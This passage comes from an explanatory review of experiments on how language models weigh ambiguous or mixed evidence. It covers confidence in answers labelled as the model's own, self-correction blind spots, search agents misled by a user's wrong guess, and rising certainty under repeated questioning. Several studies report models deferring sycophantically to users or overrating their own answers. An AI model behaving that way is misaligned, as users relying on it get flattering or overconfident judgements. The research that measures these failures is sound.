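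Distrust can also produce a positive score, as Noor and Yang's theory implies. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but a reader suspects that half of its reports are coin tosses and so treats it as right 65% of the time. If the reader's starting beliefs are accurate, those at 75% will rise to 76.7% on average and those at 25% will fall to 23.3%. This reader applies Bayes' rule correctly to a mistaken view of the source, yet scores about 0.07, similar to many of the scores in the experiment. Noor and Yang also cite a result by Molavi that when a reader may misunderstand where the evidence comes from, any change in belief is consistent with Bayes' rule unless the reader comes to believe something they had ruled out completely.

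It is also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. GPT-4o, acting as an independent observer, read the reasoning one step at a time and gave its own probability after each step. The researchers didn't ask the models for their confidence. If a model builds a case for one conclusion, the observer may become steadily more convinced even if the model's own confidence never changed. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78, and two people's at 0.88 and 0.72. These correlations show that different readers react to the text similarly, but not that the text reveals what the model believed.

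The instruction to argue only for the existing belief makes this concern more serious. It should have produced the strongest entrenchment, yet its average score was 0.082, compared with 0.075 for no instruction, and it produced all three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning. This may be because the observer's starting belief differed from the model's. For instance, a one-sided case for accepting a paper would move a sceptical observer more than one who was already convinced, which would produce a negative slope.

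Random error in measuring the starting beliefs also lowers the score, because a belief measured too high at first will usually seem to fall later. The true tendency could therefore be stronger than measured. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model is fair, because it could overrate both its own answer and other people's objections, and the two errors could cancel out.

The main limitation for the question of ambiguous evidence is that the models received no new information while they reasoned. He and colleagues say they studied only how models engage with their own reasoning and leave outside evidence to future work. Their results fit the idea that models' own reasoning strengthens their first impressions, but don't show how a model would interpret a log line that arrived afterwards.

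### Equal confidence, unequal evidence

Two readers with the same confidence may still have good reason to respond differently to new information. Suppose one engineer has seen two outages of the web shop, both due to the database, and another has seen 38, of which 29 were. If each started with no idea how often the database is to blame, a standard rule gives both the same confidence that it will be the cause next time:

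(database outages + 1) / (all outages + 2)

This is 3/4 for the first engineer and 30/40 for the second, so both are 75% sure. If the next outage is due to the link, the first should drop to 60% and the second only to 73%. An experimenter who saw only their confidence might think the second engineer was stubborn.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to test whether language models make this distinction. They showed nine open-weight models (8 billion to 397 billion parameters) either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of how many had come up heads. Both contain the same evidence, so a fair reader would respond to further tosses in the same way after seeing either one. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and calculated how many new observations each old belief was worth, which should have been 64 in every case.

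Depending on the model and the wording of the question, models gave the record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In six models, the researchers also compared cases in which the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate. In four of these models, new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike.

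Li and colleagues argue that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it and judge its strength again from whatever text they reread. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether presented as a summary or a record. Among current proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. So not all models have this weakness, and written reasoning can largely remove it, at least for a task as simple as counting.

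The researchers also told models that a source had reported a certain chance of heads, and that its past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A fair reader would discount the less reliable source from the start and drop its claim once enough tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both. A model's reading of unclear evidence can be defended as sensible distrust of a source only if the model keeps track of how reliable the source is, and most of these models did that poorly.

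A model with more evidence for its first answer could reasonably change its confidence less when clear new evidence arrives. But the ambiguous timeout should leave both engineers at 75%, however much evidence each started with, so a rise in confidence would be unjustified. If a model barely changes its confidence after a line favouring the link, it may have good grounds for its diagnosis, or it may be discounting the line. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control how much evidence the model had for its first answer, as Li and colleagues did with the coin, rather than only matching its confidence.

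## Whether it matters that the answer is the model's own

If models defend their own answers, a model should treat the claim that the database is overloaded differently depending on whether it or the engineer made the claim. Authorship should make little difference if the model is just continuing the text. Kumaran and colleagues' result with Gemma doesn't settle the question, because their prompt changed more than the stated author. Several other experiments vary authorship more directly.

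### Changing the label and changing the turn

An experimenter can tell the model who wrote the earlier answer, with a user message that reads "your previous answer was the database" in one version and "another AI's previous answer was the database" in the other. Alternatively, the experimenter can put the same answer in the model's turn in one version and in the user's turn in the other. A model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens, with special markers showing where each turn begins and whose it is, so moving the answer means placing it after a different marker.

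These manipulations test slightly different things. A label is a claim about the past, which a model can accept or reject like any other claim. It may also be informative, since a model that usually diagnoses faults well has some reason to trust a diagnosis attributed to it. Moving the sentence to another turn changes what the model has to do next. The model must reply to a user's statement and can easily correct it in that reply, but it can stop after its own statement, and correcting that statement would mean contradicting itself mid-reply. A difference between turns may therefore come from habits about how chats proceed rather than from any belief about who wrote the sentence.

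Most of these experiments use planted answers. This lets researchers compare identical answers, but a model may have no good reason to keep an answer it would never have given.

### Confidence and correction across turns

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked how confident each model was in each of the four options, showing the option either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence as the probability that the model would call the answer true, as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

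All six models were more confident in an option when it appeared as their own reply. The gap averaged 16 percentage points with the true-or-false question, 18 when the models answered in percentages and 27 when they answered in phrases. The researchers summarise this as up to 26% higher confidence, but the gap varied greatly. It was only 1.5 points when Llama 3.1 70B answered in percentages and 46 points when Qwen3-30B answered in phrases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it was 8 points with the true-or-false question, 11 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

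Exactly one of the four options is right, so a fair reader's four ratings should add up to 100%. The models' ratings totaled 135% to 243% on average, depending on the method, when the options appeared in the user's message, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's replies. The models overrated the answers in both cases, but more so when the answers appeared as their own.

The prompts also asked the model to rate "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the turn from the effect of the label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast the result with sycophancy, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. But the user in this experiment never claims to believe the answer, so there is little user opinion for the model to defer to.

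The researchers suggest that a model trusts its own reply because it would have given a different one if it had been less sure. But the replies in this experiment didn't reflect how sure the model was, because the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as its reply, and three of them were wrong.

Their remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had supplied it when asking for the model's confidence. They measured the benefit by calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, calculated over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Relabelling the answers lowered this error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method, without retraining.

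Some of that improvement comes from models giving lower ratings overall. A model that rated every option at 60% would have a calibration error of 35 points, because only 25% of the options are right. If relabelling led it to rate every option at 40%, its error would fall to 15 points, though it could tell right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference between right and wrong answers in how the models' confidence shifted. They did find a cluster of wrong answers that models rated near zero when the answer was in the user's message but as high as 60% when it was presented as their own, so relabelling probably does more than lower every rating. In ordinary use, though, a model would rate only the answer it had chosen. That answer is right far more than a quarter of the time, so the gain could be smaller.

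Models also correct their own mistakes less often than other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from 1 + 1 = 3 to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui calculated what the benchmark calls the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

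Suppose a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors when they appear in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The 14 open models that Tsui tested, none of which reasoned at length, averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

The 64.5% figure is a ratio and concerns errors that someone else inserted, so it doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they knew enough to catch. Most of the rest may have been too hard for the models, whoever had made the mistake.

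Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The error was still in the model's own turn, so the model evidently could correct it there. In Tsui's simplest example, the model writes that 1 + 1 is 3 and ends its turn. Adding "Wait" makes it continue, and in ordinary writing that word often comes before a correction. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every answer in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores don't show whether "Wait" would also lead models to abandon correct answers, as "Are you sure?" did in some sycophancy experiments.

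### Positions the model never took

Labelling an answer as the model's own or someone else's avoids the difficulty with turns, because the model's task is the same under every label. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used such labels with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. Eight models first answered each dilemma on a seven-point scale. The researchers then chose one of the six positions that the model hadn't favoured and presented it as the previous answer from the model, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting this position if it now gave the position a higher probability than its original favourite.

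The effect was largest in three of the older or smaller models. The table shows how often they adopted the planted position.

| Model | Labelled as the model's own | Labelled as the user's | Labelled as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The other five models also adopted a position more often when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another AI's, but the difference ranged from only 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a model that treats the question as a request for its settled view might reasonably repeat the answer attributed to it. But the prompt also included the dilemma, and the model had favoured a different answer on its own reading of it.

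The full label for the model's own answer began "Note that your previous answer was". To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch removed "Note that", "your" or both, using 20 of the dilemmas and four models. GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 80.6% of trials with the full label and in 10.8% with a neutral label that had neither phrase. It did so in 24.2% of trials when the label kept only "your" and in 13.3% when it kept only "Note that".

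Wang and Koch conclude that the effect depends on the word "your". The pooled results for the four models support this, as do those for Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the position in 35.8% of trials with "your" alone and 10.0% with the neutral wording. GPT-4o's results are weaker evidence. The two phrases raised its rate by about 13 and 3 points separately, but by 70 together. It may have repeated the answer because it read the full sentence as a request to do so, not because the answer was presented as its own. The wording made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

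A model that treats a position as its own should also defend it. In a second stage, Wang and Koch took the trials in which a model had adopted the planted position. They restated that position under the same label and added an argument for the one the model had originally favoured. GPT-4o still preferred the planted position in 26% of these trials, Qwen-2.5 in 86%, and the other models in 27% to 47%. Wang and Koch see this as commitment, because the models were defending a position they hadn't initially favoured. But the prompt had just repeated the planted position, and its influence alone may explain the result. Moreover, seven of the eight models abandoned the planted position in most of these trials.

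The label made no detectable difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the positions it had adopted, whether they were labelled as its own, the user's or another AI's. This is weaker evidence against the defence view than it seems, because the adopted positions probably weren't equally plausible to the model. GPT-4o adopted only 17% of the positions labelled as another AI's, presumably those it found most plausible, but 91% of those labelled as its own, including many it must have found weak. Weak positions should be easier to dislodge, so the model's own label could have protected them somewhat even though the rates were equal. Across all trials, about 22 in 100 planted positions survived the counter-argument under GPT-4o's own label, compared with about 4 in 100 under another AI's. Labelling positions as the model's own clearly gets more false ones into its answers. Testing whether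 the label also makes them harder to remove would require comparing positions that the model found equally plausible to begin with.

### Writing something by choice

People's opinions often shift towards a position they have argued for, even one they opposed, and shift more when they believe they chose to argue for it. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o for the same pattern. The model wrote an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin and then rated him on four questions. The prompt described the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model to rely on its broad knowledge rather than on the essay.

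In the larger of their two experiments, with 900 conversations, half of the prompts ordered one kind of essay. The other half told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The researchers put the ratings on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1. The gap between ratings after a positive and a negative essay was then:

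without choice: 0.846 + 0.913 ≈ 1.76

with choice: 1.241 + 1.081 ≈ 2.32

About three quarters of the gap appeared without any choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from text already in the context, since praise tends to be followed by more praise. They argue that the context can't explain the extra shift under choice, which they see as an analogue of a human sense of self. Better essays don't seem to explain the extra shift, because the effect of choice hardly changed after accounting for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality and how positive they were.

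However, the effect of choice could also come from the model simply continuing the text in a likely way. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than someone who was told to. A model that has learned this pattern will predict warmer opinions after a voluntary essay, even if it has no sense of having chosen anything.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first of the two essay experiments three times. The model wrote the essay in half of the conditions, and the user supplied it in the rest. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in every condition, including when the whole exchange arrived in one message with tags naming the author. An essay can therefore shift GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o didn't write it.

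Cummins and colleagues go further and say that such a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish text it generated from text the user provided. The experiments on confidence and error correction contradict this, because the models responded quite differently to the same words when they appeared in different turns. An effect that appears in every condition can also be larger in some than in others. The critics reran only the first experiment, so they didn't test the effect of choice, which was the main evidence for the claim about selfhood. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, say that further data invalidate the critics' evidence and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance.

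*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the pattern is automatic. It uses language models to play the participants in three classic experiments on attitude change, including one in which people describe a boring task as interesting. Actors built around psychological theories of attitude change reproduced the human results, but an actor without such a theory showed no change in any condition. These actors were imitating people instead of answering for themselves, so the study doesn't directly replicate the essay experiments.

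### Self-consistency or a learned format

A model might favour text marked as its own because it has learned something general about itself, for example that it usually has reasons for what it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. Alternatively, training may have taught the model what normally follows assistant turns and user turns. Assistants in training examples mostly give a correct answer and stop, while users often say things that need correcting.

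For error correction, the evidence favours training as the explanation. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in the example replies that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In five widely used collections, the typical reply contained none. In two collections of replies by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

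With thinking off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of errors planted in its own replies. It recovered from 79.3% with thinking still off but "Wait" added, and from 89.4% in thinking mode. It is hard to see why an attachment to its own answers would vanish when someone changes a setting or adds a word. The results are easier to explain if the model learned to correct itself in one kind of reply and not in the other.

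Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Tsui averaged the difference in internal activity between an error in the model's turn and the same error in the user's turn, which gave a direction that represents conversational role. Shifting the activity towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, while random shifts of the same size generally didn't. "Wait" hardly moved the activity along this direction, so it must work some other way. The experiment shows that a model's representation of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because the experiment doesn't show that the models have a belief about authorship.

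The format of turns can't explain everything, though. Wang and Koch's labels all appeared within a prompt of the same form, and the word "your" still affected some models. Those models must be responding to what the label means, or at least to how people write after such a label. Separating this from the effect of the turn would take an experiment that varies both. The database diagnosis would appear in either the model's turn or the user's, followed by a sentence saying that the model or another model wrote it. If only the turn matters, a diagnosis in the model's own turn should keep its advantage even when the sentence attributes it to another model. If apparent authorship matters, a diagnosis should gain an advantage when the sentence attributes it to the model, even in the user's turn.

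It is uncertain how much ownership affects current models. The effect was still sizeable when GPT-5.2 rated its confidence, but it was only 5 points for GPT-5.4 in moral dilemmas and close to zero for reasoning models that had to correct errors. An experiment with search agents found no effect of ownership. Wang and Koch point out that their newer models are also more capable, so their results can't show whether the effect weakens because models are newer or because they are more capable. A general drive to defend one's own answers should produce a more consistent effect, but plain continuation doesn't easily explain the effect where it does appear.

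Ownership may also matter more before new information arrives than afterwards. Models were more confident in answers marked as their own and adopted more positions when they were marked that way, but the label made no visible difference once GPT-4o had adopted a position and was given an argument against it. Kumaran and colleagues' results fit this, since Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight even when it could see its own answer. If so, a model that wrote the database diagnosis itself would be surer of it when the timeout arrives than one that read it in the engineer's message, but both would interpret the timeout the same way. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments on labels and turns gave the models ambiguous evidence to interpret.

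## Whether the evidence is misread, left unread or overruled

A model that attributes a failure to the database, investigates further and keeps that diagnosis may have misread an ambiguous timeout as support for it. It may also never have looked at the network logs, or it may have interpreted them correctly and kept its answer anyway. Each of these errors needs a different remedy, and only the first is a case of reading ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

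Suppose the engineer lets the model search the web shop's logs itself. The model then gets from the evidence to an answer in five steps, and a bias towards the database could enter at any of them.

| Step | What the model does | What a bias towards the database would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | chooses search terms | It searches for "database timeout" but never for lost network packets |
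| Opening | chooses which results to read in full | Network logs appear in the results, but it opens only database logs |
| Reading | works out which cause an item favours | It takes the ambiguous timeout as a sign of a database fault |
| Weighing | combines the items | It sees that a line favours the link by 4 to 1 but counts it as 2 to 1 |
| Concluding | gives an answer | It judges the link more likely but still names the database |

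Experiments that put all the evidence in the prompt don't test whether a model finds and opens it, and those that record only the final answer don't show which of the other three steps went wrong. When Sadhu and colleagues' models labelled a fact as weakening a conclusion but kept the conclusion, they seem to have read the fact correctly and gone wrong afterwards.

### Searching for the name the user suggested

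In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models tools to search for documents by keyword and open them, then recorded what the models searched for, opened and answered. A program wrote the documents, most of them a single sentence about invented people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory and the researchers knew which answer each document supported.

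For the test of confirmation bias, the program built 200 small collections of documents. In each, three first-hand records from the time named the true author of a work, three later records named someone else, and the remaining documents were irrelevant. The model could search or open documents eight times in total. The user either only asked who the author was, or also named the wrong person as the probable author, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. Xiao and Yu left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because it returned many empty replies, and more of them in one condition than in the other.

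The table shows how the wrong guess affected the other nine models. An opposing document is one that names the true author. The arrows run from trials without a guess to trials with one, and the last column covers only trials in which the model opened an opposing document.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Opposing document in results | Opposing document opened | Wrong name given after opening |
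|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |
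| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Luna and Sol mostly went wrong at the first step, by leaving evidence unread. The share of Luna's searches that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%, and Sol's from 15% to 68%. Because the tool ranks documents by matching words, a search for the wrong author's name mainly returns documents about that person. The two models rarely opened an opposing document, but when they did, they seldom followed the guess.

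They may not have been trying to confirm the guess. Someone who wants to check whether a particular person wrote a book will naturally search for that person's name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from simple repetition of the user's words. A search engine that matched meaning instead of words might have returned the opposing documents for the same queries.

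Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often didn't open them. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened them about as often as before, or slightly less, and still followed the guess more often. These three are unlikely to have misread the documents, since each document plainly names an author. More likely, they either gave too much weight to the later records or the user, or gave the user's answer against their own judgement. The experiment can't show which.

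The guess also came from the user, so the results could reflect sycophancy or reasonable trust as much as confirmation bias. A correct guess improved accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, depending on the model. But the results for Sonnet and Opus show that a model can take up a user's suggestion and check it without losing accuracy when the suggestion is wrong.

In another condition, closer to the case of a model that has already answered, models were told to state their own initial hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically clear change was a gain for GLM-5. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the user's guesses. However, a model could hardly have guessed the name of either invented author before searching, so the condition reveals little about a model that has already committed to one of two known candidates.

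### Dead ends and the order of results

Xiao and Yu also tested whether earlier work keeps an agent on the wrong track. They added ten search steps that followed a false trail to the conversation record, and compared them with ten equally long steps through irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next later turned to the productive trail in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the irrelevant steps and 23.5% with the false trail. In seven other models, the false trail reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the irrelevant steps, while MiniMax always switched. The content of the earlier work mattered, not just its length. This fits the view that models continue what is in their context, but a model might also reasonably finish a line of inquiry before dropping it.

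Xiao and Yu then summarised the false trail in text and described it either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. The label made no detectable difference in any of the ten models. Qwen3-Next came closest, but it switched less after someone else's work, which is the opposite of an ownership effect. Eight of the other nine models may have had little room to show an effect, since they had all switched in more than 80% of trials with the original histories. Xiao and Yu did not run the ninth, Fable 5, with those histories. The test concerns unfinished searches, so it doesn't contradict the ownership effects that other researchers have found for answers.

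In a separate test, the agents could use their tools only three times, and the first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. In nine models, placing the document for the wrong answer above the one for the right answer raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 percentage points. Some of Fable 5's replies were missing, so it is unclear whether this order raised or lowered its share of wrong answers. When the prompt instead contained the full text of all the relevant documents, their order had a detectable effect only in Qwen3-Next.

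Opus 5's results show that a model can look stubborn because it left evidence unread. When a document supporting the wrong answer was on top, Opus 5 gave that answer in 43% of the 142 trials in which it opened no document supporting the right answer, and in none of the 58 in which it opened one. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening a document that supported the right one.

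### Telling the agent to look harder

If agents go wrong at different steps, one instruction is unlikely to help them all. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models in a setting where the user suggested a wrong author. The first told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, and the second told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from no added instruction, first in how often the model opened an opposing document and then in accuracy.

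| Model | Search for opposing evidence | Open a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0, +30.0 | +20.0, +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5, +40.0 | +21.0, +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5, +23.0 | +4.0, +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5, +30.1 | +0.5, +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0, −10.5 | +4.0, −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5, −1.0 | −1.0, −2.0 |

The instruction to search for opposing evidence recovered almost all of Sol's loss and most of Luna's. The instruction to open a source for each candidate helped both less, probably because it covers only candidates the model has already found. An agent that has searched only for the user's suggestion may have found just one.

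GLM-5 opened hardly any more opposing documents under either instruction, but its accuracy rose by up to 30.1 points, so it must have used what it read differently. The gain was also larger than the drop caused by the wrong guess, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the guess. MiniMax opened more opposing documents under the first instruction and became less accurate under both. It already went wrong after reading the documents, so making it read more didn't address the fault. It is unclear why its accuracy fell, and Xiao and Yu treat these tests as exploratory.

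### Ambiguous evidence that never changes

The documents in these searches were mixed evidence, because they were clear but contradicted one another. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, used ambiguous evidence instead. Their benchmark, MentalLoom, contains 604 short first-person accounts of social encounters. In one, a friend, Alex, hands over two concert tickets, invites the narrator along on Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. Alex may like the narrator's company or may only be being polite.

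Eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, discussed each account over four turns. The user first asked for a list of plausible explanations for the other person's behaviour. Without changing the facts, they then asked three more times what the model thought explained it, adding first that they kept replaying the encounter, then that they still felt unsettled, and finally that they needed a clear answer. Another model labelled how certain each explanation in the replies sounded, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample.

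| Turn | Possible | Likely | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| First follow-up | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Second follow-up | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Third follow-up | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Certainty didn't build steadily as the user kept asking. Explanations in the last reply sounded more certain than those in the first, mostly because the first request was for every plausible explanation and the last was for the model's opinion. The three follow-ups are easier to compare, and across them the share of explanations called likely fell sharply and only partly recovered. Strong certainty did rise by the end, mainly in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super.

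Fong and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, sending the final request either at the end of the conversation or directly after the account. The models expressed more certainty when the request came at the end of the conversation. Since the account and the request were the same in both cases, something in the intervening turns must have caused the difference.

It could well be the user. By the final request, the user has asked twice before and described their distress, whereas a user who makes the same request directly has done neither. Fong and colleagues suggest that models may take the repeated questions as dissatisfaction with uncertainty and respond with more reassurance or decisiveness, which would be a form of sycophancy. Consistent with this, the share of explanations favourable to the narrator rose from 18.2% to 37.4% between the first turn and the last, and the share of replies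 that acknowledged the user's feelings rose from almost zero to 66.2%.

Even without user pressure, the experiment wouldn't show that the models read the evidence in favour of their first answer. Their first reply was a list, so there was no single answer to favour. The labels also don't record whether the model preferred the same explanation a turn earlier, so a model could have switched from "Alex was distracted" to "Alex enjoys your company" while sounding more certain each time. The models also received no new evidence to misread. If their earlier replies did raise their certainty, that would be closer to the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found. Deleting the models' replies while keeping the user's messages would show how much of the rise in certainty depends on those replies.

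MentalLoom shows that context can affect how a model reads ambiguous evidence before it has given any answer. When the user began by describing symptoms of low mood, the share of negative explanations in the first reply rose from 30.5% to 38.9%. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a person's low mood can affect how others behave towards them.

### One document on each side

Much discussion of confirmation bias in language models concerns mixed evidence. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a strong confirmation bias in eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first asked each model a question without any documents and had it write a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote an equally fluent passage supporting a rival answer. After filtering out unclear cases, the researchers showed the model passages supporting both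 answers and had it choose between its original answer, the rival and "uncertain".

The table shows how often ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their original answer on factual questions, such as who produced a film. It leaves out the "uncertain" replies.

| Passages for the original answer | Passages for the rival | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
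| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

With one passage on each side, GPT-4 preferred its original answer but ChatGPT preferred the rival. It is also doubtful that 65.4% is too high. If the two passages are equally strong, they cancel out, and a fair reader would keep its original answer every time. But the supporting passage contained only what the model already believed, so a fair reader might count only the opposing passage as new evidence. The right figure therefore depends on how far the model should have trusted the passages, which the experiment doesn't settle.

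Both models kept their answer more often when given two passages on each side instead of one, which Xie and colleagues take as a further sign of bias. But the larger sets included human-written text from sources such as Wikipedia, which may have differed in quality from the generated passages. GPT-4 also kept its answer more often on popular topics, up to about 80% of the time. An unbiased model might do the same, since models usually know more about those topics.

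One of their less prominent results is more relevant to uninformative evidence. When ChatGPT saw only a single irrelevant passage, it kept its original answer in 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%, so it didn't take the passage as support. The format may have encouraged the "uncertain" answers, because a model that has to answer from documents should say it is uncertain when they don't contain the answer.

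*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web documents on 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. When given one document on each side, all four models kept their original answer more often if the document supporting it came first. The effect was small in Llama 3.1 70B, at 3.5%. Once they had seen a balanced pair, models also needed more new evidence to change their answer. This could be a bias, since a balanced pair shouldn't change what later documents are worth, or it could be reasonable, because conflicting documents show that at least some of the sources are unreliable.

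Models treated some nearly worthless evidence as support for answers that contradicted their own. Naphade gave them either several independent documents against their original answer or several paraphrases of a single one. A paraphrase adds almost nothing once the reader has seen the original, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yet the four models changed their answers in 70% to 77% of cases with paraphrases, compared with 63% to 68% with independent documents. They seem to have treated repetition as agreement among sources.

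The same experiments help to distinguish misreading evidence from discounting it. The models correctly identified which side a document supported at least 76.2% of the time, but their errors may explain some of the apparent discounting. They were much worse at explaining their own decisions. When asked which document would change its answer most if removed, Llama 3.1 70B was right on only 26% of questions. An experimenter should therefore ask the model which answer a log line supports rather than how much the line influenced it.

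In both studies, the original answer is the one the model gives without documents. The researchers obtained it in a separate prompt, and it doesn't appear in the conversation as the model's earlier answer. The results therefore concern the influence of existing knowledge, and they can't be used to determine how much, if at all, having already given an answer adds to that influence.

### How much weight a prior belief keeps

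Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how models combine such existing beliefs with new information. In one of their examples, a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, but a calculator reports 137. The researchers first measured the probability the model gave each number without any suggestion. They then presented one number as the output of a tool or as a statement from the user, and measured the probabilities again. They ran over ten million trials with twelve open-weight models in eight areas, including arithmetic, logic and genetics.

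The pattern they found, which they call the evidence-integration law, is:

log odds after = *w* × log odds before + *t*

The odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one. The tilt, *t*, is how strongly the message pushes the model toward the answer it suggests. The prior weight, *w*, is how much weight the model gives its original preference. Under Bayes' rule, *w* is 1 and *t* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A model exaggerates its original preference if *w* is above 1 and discounts it if *w* is below 1.

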